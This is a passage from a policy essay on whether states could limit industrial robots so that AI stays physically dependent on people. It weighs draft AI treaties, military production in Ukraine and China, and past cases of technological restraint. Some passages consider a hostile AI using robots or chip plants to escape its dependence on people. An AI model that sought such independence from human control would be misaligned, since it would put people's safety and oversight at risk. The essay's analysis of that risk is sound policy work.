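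This is awkward for arms control, since inspections show each side how far along the other is. An agreement can compensate by changing the teams' incentives, a possibility Armstrong and colleagues mention. The worst case would be for states to exchange detailed inventories, fail to agree, and then race with better information.

They suggest that their model could apply to other technologies in which finishing first brings a large advantage. It fits ordinary robotics poorly, because there is no point at which one competitor finishes, and the hazards depend on everyone's machines, not just the winner's. The model would fit better if the first country to automate its industry gained a lasting lead, as Aschenbrenner expects.

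### Two proposals for AI

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is unusually complete, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run it. Countries would ban training AI models with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit that some models already exceed. They would also move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

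The draft treaty would not restrict most robots. It permits and encourages work on "robotics for specific tasks" and does not restrict research on industrial automation unless that research advances general AI. But it would slow the development of robots indirectly. The training limit would also apply to general-purpose models that control robots, unless the treaty's technical body made an exception, and the ban on research into better general AI would slow improvements to the AI that controls robots.

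Inspectors would monitor factories that make AI chips, and the council could cap their yearly output. But the draft sets no minimum number of workers for these factories, so an unstaffed chip plant would be legal if inspectors could track its chips. That is a serious omission for someone who wants AI to stay physically dependent on people. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. Factories could keep automating throughout, and by the end AI might need people far less than it does now.

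In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that rivals would hold back just because others did, and they expect little from treaties that nobody can verify. They would rely instead on deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. They regard the mass production of drones and robots as close to inevitable and note the reliance on Chinese components. Their strategy therefore does not support restraint in robotics, whether joint or unilateral.

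### What an agreement on robots would need

An agreement to limit robots would need a shared definition, a baseline count, more than two parties, inspection, a response to breakout (a party cheating or leaving, then quickly building more robots) and an exit rule. The draft AI treaty has provisions for all of these, but most would be harder to apply to robots.

Negotiators can express any chip's computing power as a number of H100s, but robots have no equivalent unit. A limit on all industrial robots would treat a welding arm the same as a more dexterous machine that could repair it. A limit on dexterity would suit the purpose better, but a software update can make a robot more capable overnight, so inspectors would have to keep retesting robots.

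The draft gives each country 120 days to submit a register of its large chip clusters and requires an update every 90 days. For a similar register of robots, makers and owners would have to report individual machines, because current figures are unreliable. Even estimates of humanoid shipments differ by a factor of two.

The United States and China together installed about 65% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025. Adding Japan, South Korea and Germany brings the share to about 80%. These three also matter as suppliers. If the two largest powers bought fewer robots, companies such as Japan's FANUC would have good reason to look for customers elsewhere, and countries outside the agreement could automate faster. But each new member of a council that decides by consensus can block decisions.

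The draft's inspection rules already have that problem. A country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the council approves the visit by consensus. This seems to let the United States or China block a visit to its own territory, though both would keep their own intelligence services monitoring for violations. An agreement on robots would need a better rule, such as barring the accused country from voting, and a practical way to find the machines.

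If a country breaks the agreement, the draft starts with sanctions and allows sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. Governments might consider such force if they believed a rival was about to build something that could kill everyone, but they would be very unlikely to bomb a car factory for having too many welding robots. A more believable response would be for the other countries to cut off trade and start building robots again, which works only if they can build quickly. Western countries take much longer than China to open a robot factory, so they would need some reserve capacity before they could safely sign.

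Leaving the treaty raises the same issue. The draft requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. No government would agree to disable its factory robots to leave a treaty, so the notice period might be the only protection. A year would be long enough for China to open a new robot factory in response, but not for most Western countries.

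### Would talks preserve China's lead?

If every country stopped adding robots, China would keep its advantage of about five to one over the United States, and American critics could fairly object. Scher and colleagues accept a similar drawback in their AI agreement, which would give up the American lead, because they think a race would be worse. On the table's scale, joint restraint might be worth less than 3 to the United States, which would rather race if the value were below 2.

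The United States is not catching up, which weakens this objection. In 2025, China installed robots equal to about 17% of the number it already had, compared with roughly 10% for the United States, before subtracting scrapped machines. If those rates continue, a freeze agreed later would preserve a larger Chinese lead than one agreed now. The objection is stronger if Americans expect their strength in AI to help them automate faster than China.

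Negotiators could also choose a limit other than a freeze, but every formula favors someone. An equal ceiling of two million robots would let the United States increase its stock fivefold while China added none. An equal ceiling on robots per worker, set at the current American level, would let China add about 85% while the United States added none. Each country would probably reject the formula that suited the other.

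Limiting a few uses would avoid the argument over totals. A joint rule could require chip plants to keep human staff without freezing anyone's stock of welding robots. This rule would fall most heavily on Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. China does not recognize Taiwan as a state, but Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan accepts these through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

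A broader bargain could cover both AI and robots, with the United States giving up some of its lead in AI and China some of its lead in robots. This would address the complaint that only one side was making a sacrifice. But negotiators would have to agree on how many robots a given amount of computing power was worth.

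## How factory capacity becomes military power

A robot's value to a government depends partly on how much it would help in a war. Opponents of slowing robotics assume it would help a great deal, since factories that make cars and phones can also make weapons. In CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*, written after the American war with Iran in 2026, Seth Jones quotes the historian Paul Kennedy, who found that the side with "the more flourishing productive base" has repeatedly won long wars between great powers.

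Kennedy was writing about long wars. An army that fights for three years depends mostly on what its factories make after the war starts, but in a three-week war it uses the weapons it already has.

### From a civilian factory to a weapon

An artillery shell begins as a steel bar. A press forges the bar into a hollow body, and lathes cut the body to its final shape. Many makers of car parts own similar machines, which robots can load, and employ people who can set them up. But a shell also needs an explosive filling, a fuze to set off the filling and a propellant charge to fire the shell, and car-parts plants make none of these.

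*Explosive growth* (Zayakin, 2026) used railway freight records to trace nitric acid, toluene and other ingredients of Russian explosives to a small number of chemical plants. Russia had tripled its prewar production of explosives, yet it still imported 59,000 tons of explosive materials, including finished ammunition, between August 2025 and February 2026, most likely from North Korea. Some civilian industry did help, including a pulp and paper mill in Bratsk that now supplies the arms industry with chlorates, which pulp mills normally use for bleaching.

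Guided missiles have different bottlenecks. Jones says too few suppliers make solid rocket motors, castings, forgings and seekers (the sensors that find the target).

The slowest step in production limits total output. Suppose a country can make 3 million shell bodies, 1.5 million fuzes and enough explosive for 2 million shells a year. It can finish only 1.5 million shells, and using robots to double the number of bodies would not raise that total. *Russia’s munitions race will be decided by the slowest layer* (2026), an article for the defense site Warsight, applies this reasoning to a whole war. Production plus imports must keep up with what the army uses, and stocks can cover a shortfall only for a time.

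### American conversion in the Second World War

The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Car makers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942 and turned to tanks, engines, guns and planes. This is the best-known case of civilian industry becoming military power, and people who fear falling behind in robots often have something like it in mind.

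Wartime production took longer to build up than the yearly totals suggest. Ford broke ground for its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941, more than seven months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The first complete bombers came out in the autumn of 1942, and the plant did not reach its goal of one an hour until 1944. Ford had cut hard steel dies for a fixed design, as it would for a car, but the Army kept changing the bomber, so workers at separate centers had to modify finished planes. Ford also struggled to find and keep enough workers.

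Much of the American car companies' contribution in World War II was engineers, managers and suppliers. Their assembly lines had been designed for cars, and the government paid for many new plants. Robots might shorten a conversion today, because a company can reprogram an arm more quickly than Ford could cut new dies. But someone still has to design grippers, fixtures and tests for each new product. A country attacked without warning would also have less time than the United States, which had about two years between the start of the war in Europe and its own entry, when British and French orders were already paying for factories.

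### Shells and drones in Ukraine

Ukraine made very few shells in 2024, and Russia was firing several times as many. *Ukraine Solved Its Artillery Problem* (Axe, 2026) considers this gap the main reason Ukrainian forces could not hold in the east, where they fell back from Avdiivka. Ukraine now needs around a million shells a year and makes about half. In Militarnyi's *Domestic Production Supplies Over 50% of Ukraine’s Artillery Shells* (2026), a Rheinmetall executive put the domestic share at over half, though many of the shells made in Ukraine are short- and medium-range types.

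Russia still fires far more rounds than Ukraine. Smart (2026), in *Russia Stockpiles NEW HOWITZERS Near Finland as Frontline Guns Fail*, a commentator's newsletter, puts the figure at 10,000 to 15,000 a day, down from a peak of 40,000 to 60,000. The current rate amounts to 3.7 to 5.5 million rounds a year, roughly four to five times what Ukraine needs. Ukraine therefore ended its shortage without matching Russia's output. Axe estimates that Russian advances have slowed by two-thirds since 2024.

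Russia now has a problem with gun barrels as well as shells. A 152 mm howitzer barrel lasts about 1,500 to 2,500 shots. If such guns fired all of Russia's rounds, they would wear out four to ten barrels a day, and Smart reports that factories cannot replace barrels fast enough.

Russia has also used imports to make up for weak production. The Open Source Centre, a British research group that Zayakin considers the most reliable on this point, estimated that Russia received 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds from North Korea in the twenty months to March 2025, or 2.5 to 3.5 million a year. North Korea has hardly any modern industry by Chinese or American standards. South Korean intelligence estimated a total of about 12 million rounds by July 2025 but did not publish its evidence.

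Western production has grown too. EU companies could make only 300,000 to 400,000 artillery shells a year when the full-scale war began, according to Abramovych's *НАТО наростить виробництво артилерійських снарядів до 4 мільйонів на рік* ("NATO will raise shell production to 4 million a year"). NATO plans to make 4 million a year by 2027, according to Burkov's *НАТО планирует производить 4 млн снарядов в год* ("NATO plans to produce 4 million shells a year") (2026). But in November 2026 the German arms maker Rheinmetall cut its planned output from 1.5 million shells a year to about one million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026).

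Drones are better evidence for the value of civilian industry. President Zelensky says Ukraine produces 10 million a year and now wants 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Most are small and cheap, and workers assemble many of them by hand in small workshops. Larger drones that can fly deep into Russia are much scarcer. Ukraine makes about 300 a day, or 110,000 a year, and wants to reach 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Russia's drone order for 2026 is similar, at more than 100,000. Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026) attributes both that figure and the title's claim to Ukrainian military intelligence.

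Neither army could build small drones in such numbers without Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. American law keeps these parts out of US military drones, and the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program is behind schedule. The eleven winners of its first competition were due to deliver 22,320 drones within four and a half months. When Roblin (2026) checked the program's public order tracker in August for *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, more than five months had passed. The companies had delivered 13,440 drones, and only three had finished their orders. Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of permitted parts, including motors, batteries and chips.

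*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) gives the first order as about 30,000 drones, which would make the deliveries look even worse. The Pentagon plans to buy another 60,000 from the winners of the second round and wants a total of more than 200,000 by 2027. Ukraine makes that many in about a week. The comparison is unfair if the American drones are more capable, but it still shows a bottleneck in American production. China's advantage here comes from its ordinary electronics industry, which is also its largest buyer of industrial robots.

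### China's shipyards and the "232 times" figure

The most quoted statistic about Chinese industry and war is probably that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. It comes from a US Navy intelligence slide that appeared online in 2023. *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* (Trevithick, 2023) reports that the slide put China's capacity at about 23.25 million tons and that of the United States at less than 100,000. The Navy confirmed that the slide was genuine but said its analysts had compiled it from public sources to provide context, not as a detailed study of China's commercial industry.

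Trevithick could not tell to what extent the American figure included commercial yards. Gross tonnage is also a problematic unit because it measures a ship's enclosed volume, so a container ship counts for far more than a destroyer that is much harder to build. The same slide put the fleets at 355 Chinese and 296 American warships and support vessels in 2020, a ratio of 1.2, and projected 475 Chinese and 305 to 317 American vessels for 2035, a ratio of about 1.5.

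More recent figures for ships actually built are just as lopsided. In *Charting a New Course*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Funaiole (2026) put China's share of world output in 2025 at more than 53% and the United States' share at effectively zero. CSIS's *Ship Wars* (2025) found that the state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation alone built more commercial tonnage in 2024 than the entire American industry had built since 1945.

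Funaiole and his colleagues sorted 307 Chinese shipyards by their links to the military. The 12 known to build warships produced 17% of the country's commercial tonnage between 2019 and 2024. If that share also held for capacity, counting only those yards would cut the ratio from 232 to about 40.

These yards are the clearest example of military-civil fusion, China's policy of developing its economy and its armed forces together. Warships and container ships share steel, dry docks and other equipment. Foreign customers buy about three-quarters of the commercial tonnage built at the warship yards, and Funaiole thinks revenue from these sales probably helps cover the yards' fixed costs. He also notes that warships and merchant ships need different designs and methods, so building them side by side can make a yard less efficient.

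In a long war, such yards could repair damaged warships, replace lost ones and convert merchant vessels to carry troops. American yards already have trouble keeping up with peacetime repairs. In late 2022, 18 of the Navy's 50 attack submarines were in maintenance or waiting for it.

Robots explain little of this lead. Funaiole cites an estimate that Chinese government bodies gave shipbuilders $91 billion in subsidies between 2006 and 2013, nearly half of the industry's revenue, and the yards also get cheap steel and cheap loans. China would keep most of its advantage even if both countries stopped buying robots. South Korea and Japan together still build 38% of the world's ships, which matters more to the United States than the robots it could install in its few commercial yards.

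### How long the missiles would last

A war over Taiwan might depend mostly on weapons already in stock, at least at first. CSIS's *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* concluded from a series of war games that the United States would probably run out of some long-range guided weapons in less than a week. In every round, according to Defense Daily, American forces used up their Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs) within the first week. Taiwan's anti-ship missiles lasted about as long. The table compares the average number of missiles American forces used over three simulated weeks, as reported by The Maritime Executive, with the time a manufacturer needs to build one.

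| Missile | Used in three weeks | Time to build one |
|---|---|---|
| JASSM (air-launched, mainly against land targets) | about 4,000 | around 3 years |
| LRASM (anti-ship) | about 450 | nearly 2 years |
| Tomahawk (land attack) | about 400 | around 3 years |

The LRASM figure understates the need. The missiles ran out in the first week, so 450 is probably how many the players had, and they might have fired many more with a larger supply. The real stock may be smaller than 450. The Heritage Foundation's *Chapter 6* (2026) estimates fewer than 250 operational LRASMs, against a requirement of more than 1,000.

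All these results depend on one think tank's assumptions about how the two sides would fight, and the Pentagon keeps its exact inventories secret. The war with Iran gives the results some support. Jones cites assessments that the United States may have used more than half of its stock of three types of missile-defense interceptor, although some American officials deny any shortage.

Buying robots at the start of such a war would not help. Expanding a missile factory can take 18 to 24 months, and the first additional LRASM would take nearly two more years to build. In peacetime, the size of the stock depends mainly on what governments order. Covering the shortfall of about 750 LRASMs in the Heritage estimate would cost about $2.3 billion, at roughly $3 million each. Jones mainly asks Congress to fund multiyear contracts so that suppliers will invest.

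If neither side won quickly, production would start to matter just as American stocks ran low. China would then have the larger industrial base and the shorter supply lines.

### Automated arms plants in China

There is little public evidence about robots in Chinese weapons factories. Around January 2018, Xu Zhigang, a scientist in a state program for automating arms production, told a reporter that about a quarter of the country's ammunition factories had replaced many workers with machines or begun to do so. His robots could assemble shells, bombs and rockets, and the South China Morning Post's *Why China’s ammunition factories are being turned over to robots* reported that output could triple in less than a decade. Xu had an interest in the program's success, and the factories that had only "begun" may have replaced few workers. The decade is nearly over, and no public figures seem to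 show whether output tripled.

*DSA 2022* (Shivanand, 2022) describes an automated line that can make up to 8,000 hand grenades in an eight-hour shift. The number comes from an official of the state-owned company Poly Defence, who was standing beside a model of the plant at an arms fair. The evidence for automated production of missile parts is even weaker. DroneXL (2025) summarizes a newspaper report on a Chinese technical paper about machines that scan curved surfaces with lasers, and the summary wrongly calls the PL-15, an air-to-air missile, a drone.

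China's arms plants have probably automated. Metal and machinery companies are among the country's biggest buyers of industrial robots, and forging and machining a shell body is similar to the work they do. Outsiders don't know which step in weapons production is slowest, so it is unclear how much the robots increase the number of finished weapons.

### Automated arms plants in the United States

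American arms makers disagree about using robots in their factories. In March 2026, Anduril, best known for autonomous weapons, began building its Fury combat drone at Arsenal-1, a new factory in Ohio. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) describes a largely empty floor with 22 workstations, about 30 workers and almost no automation. With one shift, each aircraft moves to the next station every five days, which gives about 50 aircraft a year, and three shifts could make 150.

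John Malone, who runs production at Anduril, used to work at Tesla and saw automation delay the Model 3. He told Breaking Defense that Anduril would add robots once early production showed where they were useful, perhaps for painting or for moving aircraft between stations (*As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1*, 2026). Anduril also made its Fury drone easier to build by choosing aluminum over titanium, avoiding castings and forgings where it could, and using a business-jet engine. The first Ohio-built Fury was finished by July, while the main hangar was still incomplete (WYSU, *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line*, 2026).

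Arsenal-1 suggests that a country can start making a new weapon without robots, and perhaps more quickly than with them. The factory has not yet shown that this works at high volume, and Anduril does not have orders for 150 aircraft a year.

The Navy, by contrast, is investing in automation. In March 2026 Hadrian, a four-year-old manufacturing company, opened a submarine-parts plant in Alabama under a $900 million contract. Hadrian aims to automate 80% of the work and train new employees in as little as 30 days. Its chief executive, Chris Power, told Defense One that the Navy's biggest problem was finding skilled workers, "so we have to automate our way out" (*Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production*, 2026).

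The Navy wants two attack submarines and one missile submarine a year, which would take about 70 million hours of work, or 35,000 full-time workers at 2,000 hours each. American yards complete about 1.2 attack submarines a year. Hadrian's 80% is still a goal, and its plant needs two years to reach full production, but the plant is the best American case for thinking that a limit on robots would weaken a navy. Hadrian is also working with Lockheed Martin (2025) on a robotic cell that machines parts for Patriot and other missiles, though the cell will not produce the rocket motors and seekers that those missiles also need.

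### Whether production decides wars

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces matters more in battle than its material strength. Since the First World War, firepower has been so lethal that troops survive only if they spread out, use cover, move in small groups while others suppress the enemy, and keep reserves in depth. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. An army that has mastered them can hold off a much larger enemy, and one that hasn't will lose large numbers of expensive weapons.

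One of Biddle's cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when the British attacked in Normandy with more than 1,000 tanks and control of the air but failed to break through a German defense in depth. He also compared the usual measures of national strength with the outcomes of wars since 1900 and found that they predicted the winner little better than a coin toss.

*Back in the Trenches*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, argued that the war in Ukraine fitted this pattern despite its new weapons. Drone production has multiplied since then, so the argument may not hold in 2026. The artillery war partly supports it. Russia has gained little ground recently despite firing several times as many shells as Ukraine, but Ukraine lost ground in 2024, when it was severely short of shells. Skill seems to make up for a large disadvantage in numbers as long as the weaker side has enough supplies to keep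 fighting, and over several years those supplies depend on its own production or on allies.

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, makes a different objection in *The Power of Nations* (2018). He thinks economic size is a poor measure of power because it counts what a country produces without subtracting what it spends on feeding, policing and protecting its people. In the nineteenth century China had a larger economy than Britain and still lost to it in the Opium Wars. As a rough measure of a country's net resources, Beckley multiplies its GDP by its GDP per person.

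Suppose two countries each produce $30 trillion a year, one with 340 million people and the other with 1.4 billion. Their GDPs are equal, but by Beckley's measure the first country is about four times as powerful because its population is smaller. The measure favors the United States over China, and it is a good reason not to treat China's lead in robots as an indicator of military strength.

By the same reasoning, slowing robotics seems to put a state at a greater disadvantage in the long run. A robot needs electricity and repairs but no food, schooling or pension, so nearly everything it adds is surplus that a government could tax and spend on weapons. If robots did most of the work, gross and net resources would be much closer, and China's large population would no longer be a disadvantage.

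### Which limits would cost military strength

A freeze on all industrial robots would weaken a state only slightly in a war of a few weeks, but much more in a war of several years. The longer war would expose losses above all in metalworking and electronics, where civilian suppliers can switch to weapons or drone parts. The effect would be greatest where skilled workers are already scarce, as in submarine building. It would be small where shortages of explosives, rocket motors or gun barrels limit output, because extra robots elsewhere in the supply chain would not produce more weapons.

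Banning humanoids from factories would make almost no military difference today, since few work there yet and there is no public evidence that any are used in arms production. Requiring chip plants to keep human staff would also do little to weaken a state's military, as long as output barely fell and the plants stayed in the country. Both judgments could change within a few years if humanoids became able to do skilled work.

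A country gives up little now by banning robots that build robots, but the ban could later put it at a greater disadvantage than any other limit on robotics. If factories where robots build robots could double their output every year, a country that had them could replace its wartime losses far faster than one without them. A government expecting a long war would be reluctant to give up that possibility unless its rivals did too.

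A limit on robotics that covered all embodied AI, drones included, could ban the weapon that both armies in Ukraine now use in the greatest numbers. The argument from physical dependence does not require banning drones, because a small attack drone cannot repair a power station. A state could restrict machines with dexterous hands and keep building drones.

Exempting arms factories from a general limit would be difficult because many of their suppliers also serve civilian customers. Funaiole found no practical way to separate military from commercial work at many of China's leading shipyards. Exempting only the arms factories would leave most of their supply chain under the limit, but exempting the suppliers too would leave little of the limit in force. Either exemption would also put the most capable robots inside weapons plants, where a hostile AI could do the most harm with them.

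A state that slowed robotics could spend more on things robots do not supply, such as larger missile stocks, spare explosives plants and second suppliers of rocket motors. These would help in the first year of a war, when new factories contribute least, but they would not make up for a rival's much larger industry in the third or fourth year.

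## What happened to states that gave up a technology

Forecasts of what a state would lose by slowing robotics are hard to check, but several states have already given up a technology that others kept. The five cases compared here are guns in Japan, American biological weapons, anti-personnel mines, American tests of anti-satellite missiles, and German nuclear power. The popular account of the Japanese case, famous as proof that a country can abandon a technology, is largely wrong.

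### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese sailors brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths copied them, and by the 1590s a Japanese army invading Korea had 40,000 gunners. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued that Japan then returned to the sword and barely used guns for more than two centuries. Watt's review, *A Giant Step Back* (1979), summarizes Perrin's explanation. Samurai had spent their careers mastering the sword and objected to facing peasants who could quickly learn to shoot, so the ruling class made gunmaking a government monopoly and let it dwindle. Perrin concluded that people can control technology. Watt doubted that the example of a peaceful feudal country closed to foreigners could prove this.

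Japanese historians have since rejected the story itself. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence, much of it from local gun registers. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the lord's warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number rose to 586 by 1836. After a major uprising in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but the next lord gave them back, which a government determined to abolish guns would hardly have allowed.

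The Tokugawa government, which ruled from 1603, restricted who could make guns and how people could use them. In 1607 it tried to confine gunmaking to one town, Nagahama, according to *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026). Smiths there later received stipends whether or not they made any guns, so they would have less reason to sell them illegally. But output in Sakai, another gunmaking town, rose from about 290 guns a year in the 1620s to 3,883 in 1653. The government licensed guns for hunting and for farmers who wanted to keep boar and deer away from their crops.

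Villages did much of the enforcement. According to Enomoto, one village refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because it considered him selfish. Lords and villagers also had an unwritten understanding not to shoot at each other. Galindo García cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation, most left over from the civil wars, yet people seldom used them in uprisings.

Gunmaking did eventually collapse. Around 1700 Sakai made about 500 guns a year, or fewer than 50 by another count. One explanation is that peace left armies with little need for new weapons. Alexander Astroth, a researcher quoted in the blogger lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021), argues instead that the government deliberately ended manufacturing and innovation. The timing gives Astroth some support. Galindo García finds that the two sharpest falls in production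 came after the government introduced new gun rules around Edo, the capital, in 1657 and after it extended such rules to the whole country a few decades later.

The military harm to Japan came late. Flintlocks had reached the country by 1643 but never spread there, while foreign armies kept improving their guns. In 1853 American warships under Commodore Perry arrived, and Japan's rulers realized they could not defend the country with the weapons they had. The government was by then too weak to pay for rearmament on its own, so it let the regional lords buy weapons, and some of them overthrew it in 1868.

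People had also evaded the controls. MLIT, Japan's ministry for land, transport and tourism, describes how the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftspeople to learn gunmaking and set up a works that operated until the nineteenth century. The government failed to stop this even though it made the lords' wives and heirs live in the capital, effectively as hostages. Inspectors of robot factories would have much less power over the people they inspected.

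### American biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American germ weapons program on November 25, 1969. In the order, published in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), he renounced lethal and incapacitating germ weapons and asked for a plan to dispose of the stocks. He still allowed defensive research, as well as research on offensive methods needed to plan a defense.

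Under the same order, the United States kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and made an exception for herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. Nixon's advisers considered germ weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States could already deter attacks with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

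The Soviet Union did the opposite, approving a massive expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. A few months later it signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons. The convention had no provision for on-site inspections. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes the plan to use genetic engineering, then new, to create germs better suited to war than natural ones. The program had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and production plants, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Western governments learned its true size only after insiders defected in 1989 and 1992.

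Part of the Soviet motive may have been a mistaken belief about the United States. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who spent over a decade interviewing former Soviet weapons scientists, think officials increased anthrax production because they believed the United States was still making germ weapons too. Nixon's public announcement had evidently failed to reassure Soviet officials, and the exception for research on offensive methods may have made it harder to believe.

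Zilinskas explains that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and that scientists presented genetic engineering as a military need so they could bring it into the country's laboratories. American restraint could not have changed the scientists' own motive. Both explanations remain uncertain because the Soviet documents are still secret and the scientists who talked took no part in top-level decisions.

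The Soviet program is also evidence against the idea that states will refuse a technology that endangers them. In 1937 a researcher who had unknowingly caught plague in an experiment traveled to Moscow and infected two other people, and all three died. The government moved the institute to an island and let the work continue. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the program continued.

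In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, but still did not restart its own offensive program. It suffered no measurable loss from its decision, although for years it faced a threat whose size it did not know.

### Anti-personnel mines

The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans mines that explode when a person steps on them or comes near. Campaigners had pointed out that these mines kept killing civilians for years after a war ended. More than 160 countries joined and have destroyed over 55 million mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out.

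Finland, which has a long border with Russia, did not join the treaty banning anti-personnel mines until 2012. It then destroyed about a million mines and relied more on other weapons, including anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine led Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to reconsider the ban, partly because Russian minefields did so much to stop Ukraine's offensive in 2023. All five gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

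The treaty's exit rule probably encouraged them to act early. A country can leave after six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war ends. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to leave before it needs the mines. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. An agreement on robots with a similar rule could lose members during a crisis, when it mattered most.

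Mines are simple and cheap, so a country that gives them up can soon replace them if it changes its mind. This probably made it easier for governments to join the ban. Rebuilding a robot industry would take years, so a government might refuse to give one up.

### Destructive anti-satellite tests

In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth. Five months earlier Russia had blown up one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station, including Russian cosmonauts, had to take shelter. The United States has more satellites than any other country, so it benefits most from a cleaner orbit.

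The United States gave up very little in return. Its navy had already shot down a satellite in 2008, and its military can still practice against targets that fall back to Earth. The pledge does not stop it from owning anti-satellite missiles or using them in a war.

By the end of 2023, 36 other countries had made the same promise, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and every member of the European Union, but most of them had no such missile to test. Russia, China and India, the other countries with a proven weapon, have not made it. All three have destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2007. Russia and China voted against a United Nations resolution on the subject in December 2022, and India abstained.

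There were no further tests in the three years after the pledge, but this is weak evidence that the pledge worked. The four countries had each carried out one test in the previous 15 years. If tests happened at random at that rate, the chance of three years without one would be about 45% even without the pledge.

### Nuclear power in Germany

Germany gave up civilian nuclear power, which supplied 22% of its electricity in 2010. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed on a phase-out in 2000, mainly because of concern about accidents and waste. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but changed its mind after the Fukushima disaster in Japan a few months later and immediately closed eight of the 17. The loss of Russian gas in 2022 delayed the closure of the last three by only three and a half months, to April 2023.

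The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures after Fukushima cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, roughly 0.1 to 0.3% of Germany's GDP at the time. Most of this was the value of lives lost to air pollution, because coal plants and imports replaced much of the nuclear power. They concluded that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents to believe the benefits outweighed the costs.

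Ben Wealer and colleagues at DIW, a German economic research institute, defended doing without nuclear power. They calculated in 2019 that building a new reactor would lose an investor almost €5 billion on average. The two estimates are compatible, since a reactor already running can be worth keeping even if nobody should build another. Wind and solar power have also grown enough for German coal power to fall to its lowest level in decades, so the early estimates of harm from coal may not apply to later years.

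Germany scrapped old machines that it had already paid for. A country that paused robotics would instead keep its old robots and go without newer, better ones, so its loss would start small and grow.

Other countries did not follow Germany in giving up nuclear power. France kept most of its reactors, and China had about four times as many in 2023 as in 2010. Germans are still exposed to an accident at Cattenom, a French plant close to the border. A country that limited its robots to keep AI physically dependent on people would likewise be exposed to the risks from other countries' robots, but on a much larger scale.

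### When restraint lasted

| | Main reason for stopping | What other countries did | Main cost | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Order at home | Kept improving their guns | Outdated weapons in 1853 | About 250 years, with many exceptions |
| US biological weapons | Little military value | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program | None that anyone has measured | Since 1969 |
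| Mines in Finland, Poland and the Baltic states | Harm to civilians | Russia never joined | Stocks to rebuild | 13 to 22 years |
| US anti-satellite tests | Debris | Russia and China refused to join | Very small | Since 2022 |
| German nuclear power | Accidents and waste | France and China kept theirs | €3 billion to €8 billion a year, by one estimate | Last reactors closed in 2023 |

States seem to hold back longer when a technology has little military value. The United States has kept its promises on germ weapons and anti-satellite tests, and gave up little by doing so. German reactors played no part in the country's defense. But a technology can look unimportant simply because a state has given it up, which would make this argument circular. Mines are the best test because the weapon stayed much the same while governments' opinion of it changed. The war in Ukraine convinced Russia's neighbors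 that mines were useful, and they left the treaty banning them within four years.

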